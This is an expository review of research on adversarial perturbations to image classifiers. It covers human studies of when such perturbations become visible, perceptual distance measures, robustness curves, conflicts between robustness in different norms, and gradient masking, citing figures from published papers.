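Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, looked at a few hundred adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs, made with two attacks on three networks, and estimated the size at which the perturbations became visible. Perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, which spread over the whole photograph, became visible at an l-infinity size of about 15, on what must be a scale from 0 to 255. Perturbations from the optimisation that Szegedy and colleagues introduced, which are concentrated on the object in the photograph, became visible only at about 100.

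No single l-infinity threshold suits both attacks. A threshold of 15 would exclude many optimised perturbations that people can't see, while a threshold of 100 would allow sign perturbations more than six times as large as the smallest visible ones. The average absolute change per pixel worked better, since it was about 15 for both attacks when their perturbations became visible. Luo and colleagues call these figures rough estimates that depend heavily on the image and the network.

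### An experiment that tests every norm

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured perturbations with a p-norm, such as l1, l2 or l-infinity. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had. A fifth assumed, without evidence, that the norm matched human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

They then tested this assumption with just noticeable differences, the smallest changes that an observer can reliably see. If people judged changes by some p-norm, all just noticeable changes to one photograph would have the same size in that norm. Two just noticeable changes of different sizes are enough to refute this, so researchers don't need to know what the size is.

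Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 × 299 pixels. They pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step, and stopped when they noticed a difference. They could return to the original at any time. Each photograph had ten perturbations. Two followed the directions of the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent attacks on a network called Inception V3. The other eight changed a chosen set of colour values by equal amounts, raising those below 128 and lowering the rest. The sets ranged from one red value to all 268,203 values in the photograph.

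Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. To identify inattentive participants, they included four trials in which heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20. They kept only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of that point in all four trials. The results therefore describe attentive observers, and casual viewers might notice less.

The table gives the median size at which participants noticed each perturbation, with pixel values from 0 to 255. In the last row, size is the l2 distance between the outputs of Inception V3's last hidden layer for the original and the changed photograph.

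| Measure | Photograph | One perturbation | Median size | Another perturbation | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | Panda | Fast gradient sign method | 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 8,928 |
| l2 | Macaw | Projected gradient descent | 1,049 | Every value in the photograph | 4,402 |
| l-infinity | Cat | Patch of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 | Patch of 101 × 101 pixels | 12 |
| Network features | Macaw | 288 scattered red values | 1.8 | Projected gradient descent | 13.6 |

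If the two perturbations in the same row had the same distribution of sizes, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10¹¹ experiments.

The two patches on the cat show that l-infinity ignores the number of changed pixels, while l2 gives it too much weight. People noticed the large patch when each value had changed by only 12, because more pixels had changed. When people noticed each patch, the small one had an l2 size of about 594 and the large one about 2,099. A norm between the two, with p of about 4.4, would give both patches the same size at that point.

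Other pairs of perturbations rule out every p-norm at once. When s values all change by the same amount a, the p-norm of the perturbation is a × s^(1/p), so two perturbations that change the same number of values have the same norm only if a is the same. On the cat, participants noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at a median a of 62, but at 37 when the 288 red values were around the eyes. On the panda, they noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at 57.5, but at 31 when the 288 changes covered all three colours of 96 pixels. No choice of p can explain either difference, because a norm does not depend on where the changes are or which colours change together.

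Whether neighbouring pixels change in the same direction also matters. The l1 figure for the fast gradient sign method on the panda corresponds to a change of about 4 in each of the 268,203 values. When the contrast was reduced instead, by moving all the values towards the middle of the range, participants didn't notice until the change reached 9.5. Both perturbations change nearly every value by a fixed amount, so the second is more than twice as large as the first in every p-norm. But the sign method raises some values and lowers others nearby, which produces grain, and people notice grain sooner than an even loss of contrast.

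Changing more pixels can make a perturbation harder to see. In the panda photograph, participants noticed a perturbation of the 101 × 101 patch at a median of 6, compared with 9.5 when it covered the whole photograph. Sen and colleagues suspect that the patch's edge stood out against the black-and-white fur.

### How badly each measure fits

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, summarised the same experiment with one number per measure. For each photograph, they took the just noticeable sizes of the ten perturbations and divided the largest by the smallest. A measure that matched perception would give a ratio of 1.

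| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| l3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| l-infinity | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| Structural similarity | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features (l2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

These figures leave out trials in which participants gave up because they saw no change even at the maximum of 128. That happened in about half of the trials with a single changed value. When Sen and colleagues counted the size in those trials as infinite and used the lower quartile of each group, the ratios ranged from 5.7 to 20.3 for l3 and from 17.1 to 24.2 for l-infinity.

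The very large ratios come partly from including changes to a single value, which have a tiny l2 size compared with a change to the whole photograph. But the l2 norm fails even without them, since the l2 sizes of the two macaw perturbations in the earlier table differ by a factor of four. The 2019 paper picked l3 as the best approximation because the just noticeable sizes varied least when measured in l3. By the ratio, l3 is best for the macaw and the cat, while l-infinity is slightly better for the panda.

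### A norm as a cautious limit

These results show that p-norms don't accurately describe what people notice, but a norm can still serve as a conservative bound. If the limit is below the size of the smallest perturbation people notice, they won't notice any perturbation within it. Such a limit has to be very small, and it excludes many larger perturbations that people wouldn't notice.

In examples from Sen and colleagues, the common l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows some perturbations that people notice and excludes some that they don't. People noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation on the panda from 4/255, so the upper half of the allowed range is visible. They didn't notice the small patch on the cat until 35/255, although Inception V3 classified the cat as a lynx from 20/255. Defending the network only against changes up to 8/255 would miss attacks between 20/255 and 35/255 that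 a typical participant couldn't see.

Reducing the budget to 3/255 would solve the problem on the panda but exclude even more of the invisible attacks on the cat. It might still not be fully safe, because the figures are medians, so many participants noticed changes sooner, and an eleventh perturbation could have been more visible than the ten tested. A cautious l-infinity limit for invisibility would therefore be only a few steps of 1/255, close to what the argument from pixel precision supports.

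The experiment is strict in that participants could compare each image with the original. Sen and colleagues point out that a real inspector may never see the original. They used only three photographs, so their exact figures may not apply to other photographs.

### Detection without the original alongside

In more recent studies, people see one image at a time and are asked whether it has been altered. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people through Prolific and showed each of them 50 bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. The photographs showed ten birds, each in one unaltered version and four with l-infinity perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before the test, participants saw an example at 8/255 beside an unaltered photograph, and another at 1/255 to warn them that the changes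 could be hard to see.

Participants mostly missed the smallest perturbations. They identified images perturbed at 4/255 more than half of the time and those at 8/255 more than 80% of the time. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that 8/255 may be too noticeable for a successful adversarial example. They consider smaller perturbations more dangerous when people supervise a classifier, because an operator who sees noise in an image can work out why the classifier failed.

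Attacks can fool an undefended network without visible changes. In the same paper, such a network's accuracy on the birds fell from 73.72% to 0.15% at 1/255. Whether people notice perturbations of 8/255 therefore matters mainly for networks that withstand smaller ones.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, obtained much lower detection rates for M-Attack-V2, their attack on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Ten groups of people looked at 50 images in random order, half of them perturbed, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean".

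| l-infinity budget | Perturbed images identified | Clean images identified | All images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 93.1% | 60% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 98% | 70% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. People could therefore detect some of the perturbations, but they missed more than half even at 16/255.

### Why the results disagree

At the same budget of 8/255, participants identified more than 80% of the perturbed images in one study and 27.4% in the other. Part of the difference may come from how readily people called an image perturbed. Four fifths of the bird photographs were perturbed, compared with half of the images in the later study. People who find that most images are perturbed may start giving that answer when unsure, which raises the detection rate even though they can't see the perturbations any better. Zhao and colleagues' participants were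 cautious, calling only 2% to 7% of the clean images perturbed.

Participants in the bird study also had more help. They had seen an example of strong noise, and each bird appeared in five versions, so they could learn what the unaltered photograph looked like. Bird photographs often have smooth, blurred backgrounds, where noise is easier to see than on a busy texture.

Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on the attack. With a budget of 8/255, M-Attack-V2 made an average absolute change of about 6/255 per value. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues gave ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They told participants that exactly half were perturbed, although all were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

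| Attack | Images chosen as perturbed | Average absolute change, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 0.054 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 0.059 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 0.030 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 0.038 |

Participants had to choose half of the images, so the four percentages must average 50% and are not detection rates. They do show that perturbations with the same l-infinity budget can look very different. The average pixel change explains only part of this, because AnyAttack changed the pixels slightly less than SSA-CWA on average, yet people chose its images far more often.

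In the study by Kamal and colleagues, election-security experts judged printed ballots and chose from a short list of perturbation sizes. They chose 16/255 in l-infinity and 2 in l2. The next options were 32/255 and 3, so the actual limits could be considerably higher than the chosen values. Printing may also hide a faint pattern. After Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned the l-infinity examples, the perturbations differed from the digital versions by a root mean square of 0.062, almost equal to the 16/255 limit (0.063).

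The same panel of experts chose a limit of 64/255 per pixel for attacks restricted to 20 of a bubble's 2,000 pixels, four times the limit for attacks that could change them all. Luo and colleagues also estimated that people tolerate larger changes when an attack concentrates them.

Even for the fast gradient sign method, estimates of when people notice the perturbation differ by a factor of almost four, from 4/255 for the panda image to about 15/255 from Luo and colleagues. The lower estimate comes from people who could switch back to the original and were waiting for the first visible difference, while the higher one is a rough judgement across many photographs. A researcher who calls 8/255 invisible therefore has to say who is looking, at which images, and whether they can see the original.

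### Structural similarity

Since norms ignore where and how pixels change, researchers have looked for distances that match human vision better. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two images in small windows. Let μ be the average pixel value in a window, σ the standard deviation and σ_xy the covariance between the original window x and the changed window y. The usual form is

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁) × (2σ_xy + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂),

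where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

The second factor accounts for the way texture hides noise. Suppose noise raises or lowers each pixel at random by 4/255, and C₂ has its usual value of 0.0009 for pixels between 0 and 1. In a perfectly flat window, such as clear sky, the second factor falls to 0.79. In a strongly textured window, with σ_x = 0.2, it falls only to 0.997. Both perturbations have the same l2 and l-infinity size, but the noise is much easier to see in the sky.

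SSIM still did badly in the experiment of Sen and colleagues, where its ratios were above 10,000. SSIM averages over windows, and a change to one pixel leaves almost all of them untouched, so the score hardly changes even if an attentive person can see the dot. On the panda, people also noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation and the even loss of contrast at significantly different SSIM scores, though neither is a single-pixel change.

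### LPIPS and colour distance

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal features at each location. The comparison uses weights fitted to human judgements of which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. LPIPS can therefore respond to patterns that a pixel norm ignores.

Sen and colleagues did not test LPIPS, but they tested a simpler version of it, a distance between network features that was not fitted to human judgements. It performed poorly on adversarial perturbations, probably because the attacks were built to fool Inception V3, whose features the distance used. On the macaw, the adversarial perturbation had moved those features 13.6 units by the time people noticed it, compared with 1.8 for the scattered red values. Fitting the weights to human judgements may reduce this problem, but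 any distance based on a network can share the network's weaknesses. Such a distance also makes the allowed region depend on a network, which is awkward if the classifier under test has learned similar features.

Colour-difference formulas such as CIEDE2000 convert pixel values into coordinates in which equal distances look roughly equally different. They could account for people noticing a change sooner when all three colours of a pixel change together. However, they compare only two colours at a time, so a photograph of 299 × 299 pixels gives 89,401 distances that still have to be combined. Taking the largest brings back the weakness of l-infinity, and taking the root of the sum of squares brings back the weakness of l2.

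All of these distances also need a threshold. Researchers can't tell from an SSIM score of 0.95 whether people will notice the change. LPIPS was trained on judgments of which of two images looks closer to the original, and such judgments can rank distortions without showing where they become visible. Researchers would have to set the threshold with experiments like those above, and it would again depend on the viewers and their task.

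A limit on SSIM is no more reliable than a limit on a norm for preserving the true class. SSIM averages scores over windows of the image, and a short stroke that turns a 3 into an 8 by closing its left side leaves most windows unchanged, so the average can stay high.

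## How the choice changes conclusions about classifiers

Neither human labels nor visibility tests establish one correct threshold for a whole dataset, so it matters how much a conclusion about a classifier depends on the threshold. Researchers can measure this by testing the classifier at many thresholds.

### Robustness curves

Risse and colleagues recommend plotting a robustness curve, which shows how a classifier's error grows with the size of the allowed perturbation. For a classifier f and a norm N, the height of the curve at a budget ε is

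E(ε) = the share of test images x for which f gives a wrong answer on some x + r with N(r) ≤ ε.

E(0) is the ordinary error rate, and the robust accuracy at budget ε is 1 − E(ε). The curve never falls as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. It is steep where many images have a minimal perturbation of size close to ε, and it reaches 50% at the median minimal perturbation.

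The curves of two classifiers can cross. In a toy dataset by Risse and colleagues, one classifier fails on half of the points both at some budget and at twice that budget, while the other fails on none at the smaller budget and all of them at the larger one. Which classifier looks much better therefore depends on the budget.

The same thing happens on CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues compared small networks that had the same design but were trained differently. The methods included ordinary training, adversarial training, training on a provable upper bound on the loss, and two versions of maximum-margin training, which pushes the boundary between classes away from the training images. One version was combined with adversarial training, and the other enlarged the margins in l1 and l-infinity together. The table gives the share of test photographs that each network misclassified under attack.

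| Training method | Error at l-infinity 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Maximum margin with adversarial | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Provable limit on the loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Maximum margin in l1 and l-infinity | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255, the threshold based on pixel precision, and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255, the customary threshold. The two thresholds would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about adversarial training.

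These networks are far weaker than current ones, and the attacks give only a lower bound on the true error. The perturbation sizes used in training may also explain part of the reversal. Risse and colleagues list 2/255 for one of the maximum-margin networks, so a test at 8/255 allows perturbations four times as large as those it was trained to resist.

Testing two classifiers at a few budgets can't rule out a change in their ranking between those budgets. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite lists of budgets that share no budget, there are two classifiers and a dataset such that the first classifier has the lower error at every budget on one list and the second has the lower error at every budget on the other. Their construction places points along a line and gives each classifier a different cutoff. Both classifiers are perfect without perturbations, but the distances from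 the points to the two cutoffs alternate, so the two errors rise alternately as the budget grows.

### When the curve bends at the training budget

A curve can also show that training has tuned a classifier to one threshold. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks, one for digits and one for clothing, became steeper near 0.1, the l-infinity budget used to train them. They suggest that training may move the boundary just beyond the budget for many images, which would lower the error at the official threshold without making the network's answers more like a person's.

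Accuracy falls much more abruptly for the digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained at an l-infinity budget of 0.3. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* reports that this network had a robust accuracy of 88% at 0.3 and a median minimal perturbation of 0.34. Its accuracy therefore fell from 88% to 50% when the budget grew by only 0.04, or about ten steps of 1/255.

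That paper's own Binary ABS classifier had a lower robust accuracy at 0.3 (77%) but a larger median minimal perturbation (0.44). The paper notes that a threshold of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. People already relabel some digits at 0.3 and many more at 0.4, so neither threshold is correct for every digit, but choosing one over the other reverses the ranking of the two classifiers.

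### One set of digit classifiers in three norms

Changing the norm reorders the digit classifiers more thoroughly. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* compared six of them in l-infinity, l2 and l0 (the number of changed pixels).

ABS ("analysis by synthesis") has a separate generative model for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, it searches each model for the digit that best explains the image, then chooses the class with the best explanation. Binary ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white. The comparison also included an ordinary network, a network that rounds its input, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image.

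In the paper, many attacks were run on each classifier, and the smallest successful perturbation was kept for each image. The first three columns of figures give the median size of these perturbations.

| Classifier | Median, l-infinity | Median, l2 | Median, pixels changed | Robust accuracy, l-infinity 0.3 | Robust accuracy, l2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 | 0% | 8% |
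| Network with rounding | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 | 64% | 3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.19 | 1.5 | 10 | 22% | 53% |
| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 | 88% | 35% |
| Binary ABS | 0.44 | 1.3 | 36 | 77% | 39% |
| ABS | 0.23 | 2.3 | 22 | 8% | 80% |

The network of Mądry and colleagues ranks first against l-infinity attacks at 0.3, below the nearest-neighbour classifier against l2 attacks, and last when the attack can change only a limited number of pixels. ABS is clearly best against l2 attacks, but l-infinity attacks at 0.3 fool it on almost every image. Rounding the input raises the median l-infinity perturbation needed to fool an ordinary network from 0.08 to 0.34 but slightly lowers the l2 median.

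In the paper's table, the adversarially trained network is somewhat more robust than the undefended one in l2 (1.4 against 1.1) and less robust in l0 (4 pixels against 9). This doesn't quite support the paper's summary, which states that the two networks are equally vulnerable in both norms.

An l2 perturbation of 1.4, about the size of turning two black pixels white, can fool the network. Fooling it in l-infinity takes a perturbation of 0.34, which can have an l2 size of up to 9.5. The network resists large changes spread over the whole digit but can be fooled by much smaller ones concentrated in a few pixels. An l-infinity test at 0.3 can't detect this weakness.

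The failures in l2 are probably real errors, because a perturbation size of 1.4 is just below 1.5, half the smallest l2 distance between digits of different classes. The paper also describes the perturbations for this network as clearly visible but with little meaning to a person. But many of the minimal perturbations for ABS moved the digit towards another digit, so some of its failures may reflect ambiguous images.

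The figures for ABS are less certain than the others. ABS makes gradients hard to compute, which the paper acknowledges may be an unfair advantage, so the attacks may have missed smaller perturbations. The paper's estimated lower limit on the perturbation size for ABS averages 0.69 in l2, far below the median of 2.3 that the attacks reached.

### An attack that ignores the l-infinity limit

Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their digit network in a public competition, with a limit of 0.3 on the change to each pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Breaking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped this limit. Their attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's l1 size, its squared l2 size and a penalty for failing to change the network's answer. The l1 term favours changing a few pixels a lot. They built the perturbations against three undefended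 networks and then tested them on the defended one, without using the defended network's gradients.

The table compares two settings of this attack with projected gradient descent, the l-infinity attack used to train the network, run here with a budget of 0.8.

| Attack | Success rate | Average l1 size | Average l2 size | Average l-infinity size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1-based, low confidence | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
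| l1-based, higher confidence | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.8 |

"Confidence" is how far the attack pushes the undefended networks past the point where their answers change. Higher confidence makes a perturbation more likely to work on another network, but also larger.

These results weaken the idea that the l-infinity norm alone is enough to measure distortion. Perturbations from the low-confidence attack and projected gradient descent have the same average l-infinity size, but their l2 sizes differ by a factor of five, and Sharma and Chen show that the low-confidence attack's images look much cleaner. The results don't refute the claim that the network resists changes of up to 0.3, because the successful perturbations were larger.

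The 99.6% figure is weaker evidence that the network makes errors than the l2 median of 1.4, although the median came from a less dramatic experiment. The perturbations behind the 99.6% figure had an average l2 size of 5.8, well above the 3.96 at which Goodfellow had already shown a class change, and Sharma and Chen didn't ask people to label the images. The cleaner images they show come from the setting that fooled the network only 39.9% of the time.

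Sharma and Chen also retrained the network at larger l-infinity budgets. At 0.3, its accuracy was 91% under the attack used in training. At 0.4, its accuracy was 11% with or without an attack, about what a network scores if it gives every digit the same answer. They attribute this to the visible distortion. But later papers trained digit networks successfully at 0.4, so the low accuracy came from this training procedure, not from a limit on what a network can learn.

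### Why robustness in one norm can cost robustness in another

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) explains the conflict with a task that has one strong clue and many weak ones. Each input belongs to either a positive or a negative class. Its first value is +1 or −1 and usually matches the class. Another 10,000 values are random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 for the positive class or −0.03 for the negative class.

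Either kind of clue is enough for an accurate classifier. One classifier uses only the first value. Another adds up the weak values. For the positive class, this sum has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time.

An l-infinity perturbation of 0.06 can lower every weak value of a positive input by 0.06, which moves the average from +0.03 to −0.03. The weak values then look exactly like those of a negative input, and the second classifier fails. The first classifier is hardly affected, because 0.06 can't change the sign of a value of 1. Under an l1 budget of 2, the first classifier fails instead, because the attacker can turn the first value from +1 to −1. The second is hardly affected, because the attacker can change the sum of the weak values by only 2.

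Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do well against both perturbations. An input whose first value is positive and whose weak values lean negative could be a positive input after the l-infinity perturbation or a negative input after the l1 perturbation, so any answer is wrong for one of the two originals. The accuracies under the two perturbations therefore add up to at most 100%, and their average is at most 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

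The argument also works for l2. Changing a single value by 2 has size 2 in both l1 and l2, so an l2 budget of 2 allows the same reversal of the first value.

The two thresholds in the proof can't both be correct, because the mixed input would then have two true classes, like the halfway image between a 3 and an 8. The task therefore requires robustness to some changes that alter the true class. With correct thresholds on real images, people would give an image the same label after either kind of perturbation, so a classifier that labelled images as people do would resist both. The theorem doesn't rule out classifiers of real images that are robust in both norms. Tramèr and Boneh describe such tasks as much simpler than real data, and suggest that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial clues with similar properties.

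A linear classifier for real digits shows how training can create the conflict. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) uses Goodfellow and colleagues' task of telling 3s from 7s to compare training on fast gradient sign perturbations with weight decay, which penalizes large weights in the training loss.

Adversarial training in l-infinity favors weights with a small l1 norm, which limits how far a perturbation can shift the score. It tends to leave large weights on only a few pixels. Weight decay based on the l2 norm spreads the weights more smoothly, as the penalty in Tanay and Griffin's classifier did.

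Under l-infinity perturbations of size 0.25, the adversarially trained classifier misclassified about 29% of digits, compared with 59% for the classifier trained with weight decay. Both misclassified about 4% of unaltered digits. Galloway and colleagues then set pixels to white where the adversarially trained classifier had its largest positive and negative weights. Changing about 20 pixels this way reduced its accuracy to zero. The undefended classifier withstood this attack well but failed against l-infinity perturbations, while the one with weight decay was reasonably robust to both.

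Adversarial training therefore wins the l-infinity test and loses the pixel test because of the arithmetic of the norms. The pixel attack used one classifier's weights, so it was not equally hard on all three classifiers. It still shows that the low l-infinity error came with a weakness the l-infinity test could not measure.

### How gradient masking hides the difference

A weak attack can make robustness seem to transfer between norms when it doesn't. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a classifier's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though a successful perturbation exists.

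Tramèr and Boneh trained separate digit networks on perturbations of up to 0.3 in l-infinity, 2 in l2 and 10 in l1. They also trained one network on all three kinds, using whichever perturbation most increased the loss for each image. For the l2 tests, they used two gradient-based attacks (projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack) and the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's predicted labels. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 digits.

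| Training | l2: projected gradient descent | l2: Carlini and Wagner | l2: Boundary Attack | l2: worst of all attacks | l-infinity: worst of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% | 91.1% |
| l2, 2 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three norms | 75.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 56.0% | 71.7% |

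When l2 perturbations are found with the Boundary Attack, the accuracy of the l-infinity-trained network falls to 14%, and with all attacks combined it is hardly better than that of an ordinary network. From the gradient attacks alone, we would conclude that l-infinity training gives slightly better l2 robustness than l2 training.

The thresholding filters in the network's first layer explain the difference. A filter that ignores pixel values below 0.3 has a gradient of zero at a black pixel. An l2 attack could change the answer by raising a few black pixels above 0.3, but the gradient doesn't indicate which ones. The zero gradient doesn't hinder an l-infinity attack limited to 0.3, which can't raise a black pixel above 0.3 anyway. An attack that uses only the network's answers doesn't need a gradient at the original image, because it can start with a large successful perturbation and shrink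 it.

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* found the same problem in the network of Mądry and colleagues. The basic iterative method in l2 gave a median minimal perturbation of 4.8, and Mądry and colleagues had reported a figure above 5, but the Boundary Attack gave a median of 1.4. A claim that a network is robust in a second norm therefore needs to be tested with an attack that doesn't depend on gradients.

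### Transfer between norms on photographs

Photographs have no large gap between dark and light pixels that a filter could use, and robustness transfers between norms better than it does for near-binary images, though unevenly. Tramèr and Boneh trained one CIFAR-10 network against l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 and another against l1 perturbations of up to about 7.8. The l-infinity network had an accuracy of 71.0% against l-infinity perturbations but only 16.4% against l1 perturbations. The l1 network had 66.2% against l1 and 53.4% against l-infinity. Someone who tested only in l-infinity would choose the first network, although the second is much better against an attacker who can use either norm.

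Risse and colleagues found that, for maximum-margin networks on CIFAR-10, l-infinity training helped more than l2 training against perturbations in both norms. The l2 budget was 0.1. If the l-infinity budget was 2/255, the value they list for such a network, it allowed perturbations with an l2 size of up to 0.43, so the l-infinity network may have done better because it trained on larger perturbations.

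The ranking of classifiers may still differ between norms when the curves look alike. In the same experiments, the network trained in l2 was more robust than the one trained for l1 and l-infinity margins when tested with an l-infinity budget of 2/255, but less robust when tested with an l2 budget of 0.1.

This can happen even with linear classifiers, whose curves have the same shape in every norm. Converting from l-infinity to l2 stretches each classifier's curve by its own factor, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. Suppose this factor is 20 for classifier A and 5 for classifier B. Suppose also that A's minimal l2 perturbation is 1 for half the images and 3 for the other half, while B's is 2 for every image. The two curves then cross at 2. In l-infinity, A's minimal perturbations are 0.05 and 0.15, and B's are all 0.4, so the curves no longer cross and B is at least as robust as A at every threshold.

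Galloway and colleagues also ran their comparison on CIFAR-10. They trained a four-layer network with adversarial training and weight decay, and compared it with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had about 250 times as many parameters. The small network was less accurate under l-infinity attacks of up to about 40/255 and more accurate under larger ones. It was also more accurate when more than about 11% of the colour values in a photograph were swapped at random. With 26% swapped, its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 31.7% for the larger network.

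The l-infinity crossing provides little evidence about errors, because 40/255 (about 0.157) is well above half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes. Random swapping also isn't a worst-case attack. The two networks differ in size and design as well as weight decay, so we can't tell which difference mattered. A cleaner comparison is between the small network adversarially trained with weight decay and the same network adversarially trained without it. Weight decay raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points for most l-infinity budgets below 16/255, and it also helped against random swapping. The direct evidence therefore supports adding weight decay to adversarial training, but not replacing one with the other.

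For undefended networks, the choice of norm hardly affects the conclusion that they are vulnerable. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, gave l1 attacks their usual budget but also capped the change to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, one attack with an l1 budget of 4 fooled an undefended wide network on 96.9% of the photographs it had classified correctly. With changes capped at 8/255, the attack still succeeded on 93.0%, so most of these photographs also have adversarial examples within the customary l-infinity budget. Across 18 combinations of attacks, datasets and undefended networks, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the successes.

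The attacks had originally made much more concentrated changes, but they could succeed without them. Clipping a finished perturbation to the same cap worked far less well than enforcing the cap during the search, by up to 88 percentage points. Shirian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks varied more in their response to the cap. The shape of the perturbation therefore matters most for these networks, which are the ones researchers most want to compare.

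### Two robust accuracies that do not share a scale

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the RobustBench results for 186 adversarially trained models on several datasets, published up to 2024. The best model in l-infinity on CIFAR-10, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. It leads the network of Bartoldson and colleagues by less than 2 percentage points, which is small compared with the share of attacked images that people no longer give their original label.

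| CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 98 | 20 |
| Average ordinary accuracy | 87.49% | 91.79% |
| Average robust accuracy | 53.44% | 76.36% |
| Average loss of ordinary accuracy, compared with a similar network without robust training | 7.59 points | 3.50 points |

The 23-point gap in robust accuracy depends on the budgets at which the accuracies were measured, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity. Most conversion rules match 8/255 to an l2 budget well above 0.5. The l2 accuracies would be lower at such a budget, but we can't tell by how much from the averages at 0.5. We therefore can't conclude from the gap that networks are more robust to l2 perturbations than to l-infinity ones.

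The averages also cover different sets of models. The l-infinity list has almost five times as many models, including one with an ordinary accuracy of only about 45%, whose robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed about 45%. A list with more old or weak models has a lower average whatever the norm.

The measured loss of accuracy from robust training also depends on the norm and threshold. In the last row of the table, robust training lowers accuracy by 7.59 points for l-infinity and by less than half as much for l2. Bunzel takes the difference as consistent with 0.5 in l2 being the weaker threat. These losses are approximate, because more than half of the CIFAR-10 models had no published figure for exactly the same design and were compared with similar networks instead.

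To compare norms fairly, researchers have to test the same networks under each norm, over a range of budgets. *Auto-ART* (2026) sets up such a test for ten networks from the l-infinity ranking, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, using five budgets each in l-infinity and l2 and four in l1. The l2 budgets run from 0.1 to 2.0, which covers the customary 0.5 and all the usual l2 conversions of the l-infinity budget 8/255. The largest l-infinity budget, 0.3, exceeds the full distance between the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes, so failures at budgets that large can't count as errors without further evidence.

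### Training for several norms at once

If a network is robust in only one norm, the obvious remedy is to train it on perturbations in several. Tramèr and Boneh tried training on either the most damaging perturbation for each image or one perturbation of every kind. They counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all the attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the first strategy gave an accuracy of 61.1% against l-infinity and l1 together. The specialised networks had reached 71.0% in l-infinity and 66.2% in l1, so a network that matched both could have reached 66.2%. Covering both norms therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, much less than ignoring one did.

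On digits, the same strategy reached only 52.4% accuracy against l-infinity, l2 and l1 together, although separate networks for each norm reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5%. Part of the shortfall came from gradient masking. The network learned to ignore small pixel values, which protected it in l-infinity but also made the l2 and l1 attacks used in training fail. Because those attacks failed, training did not correct the network's remaining weakness.

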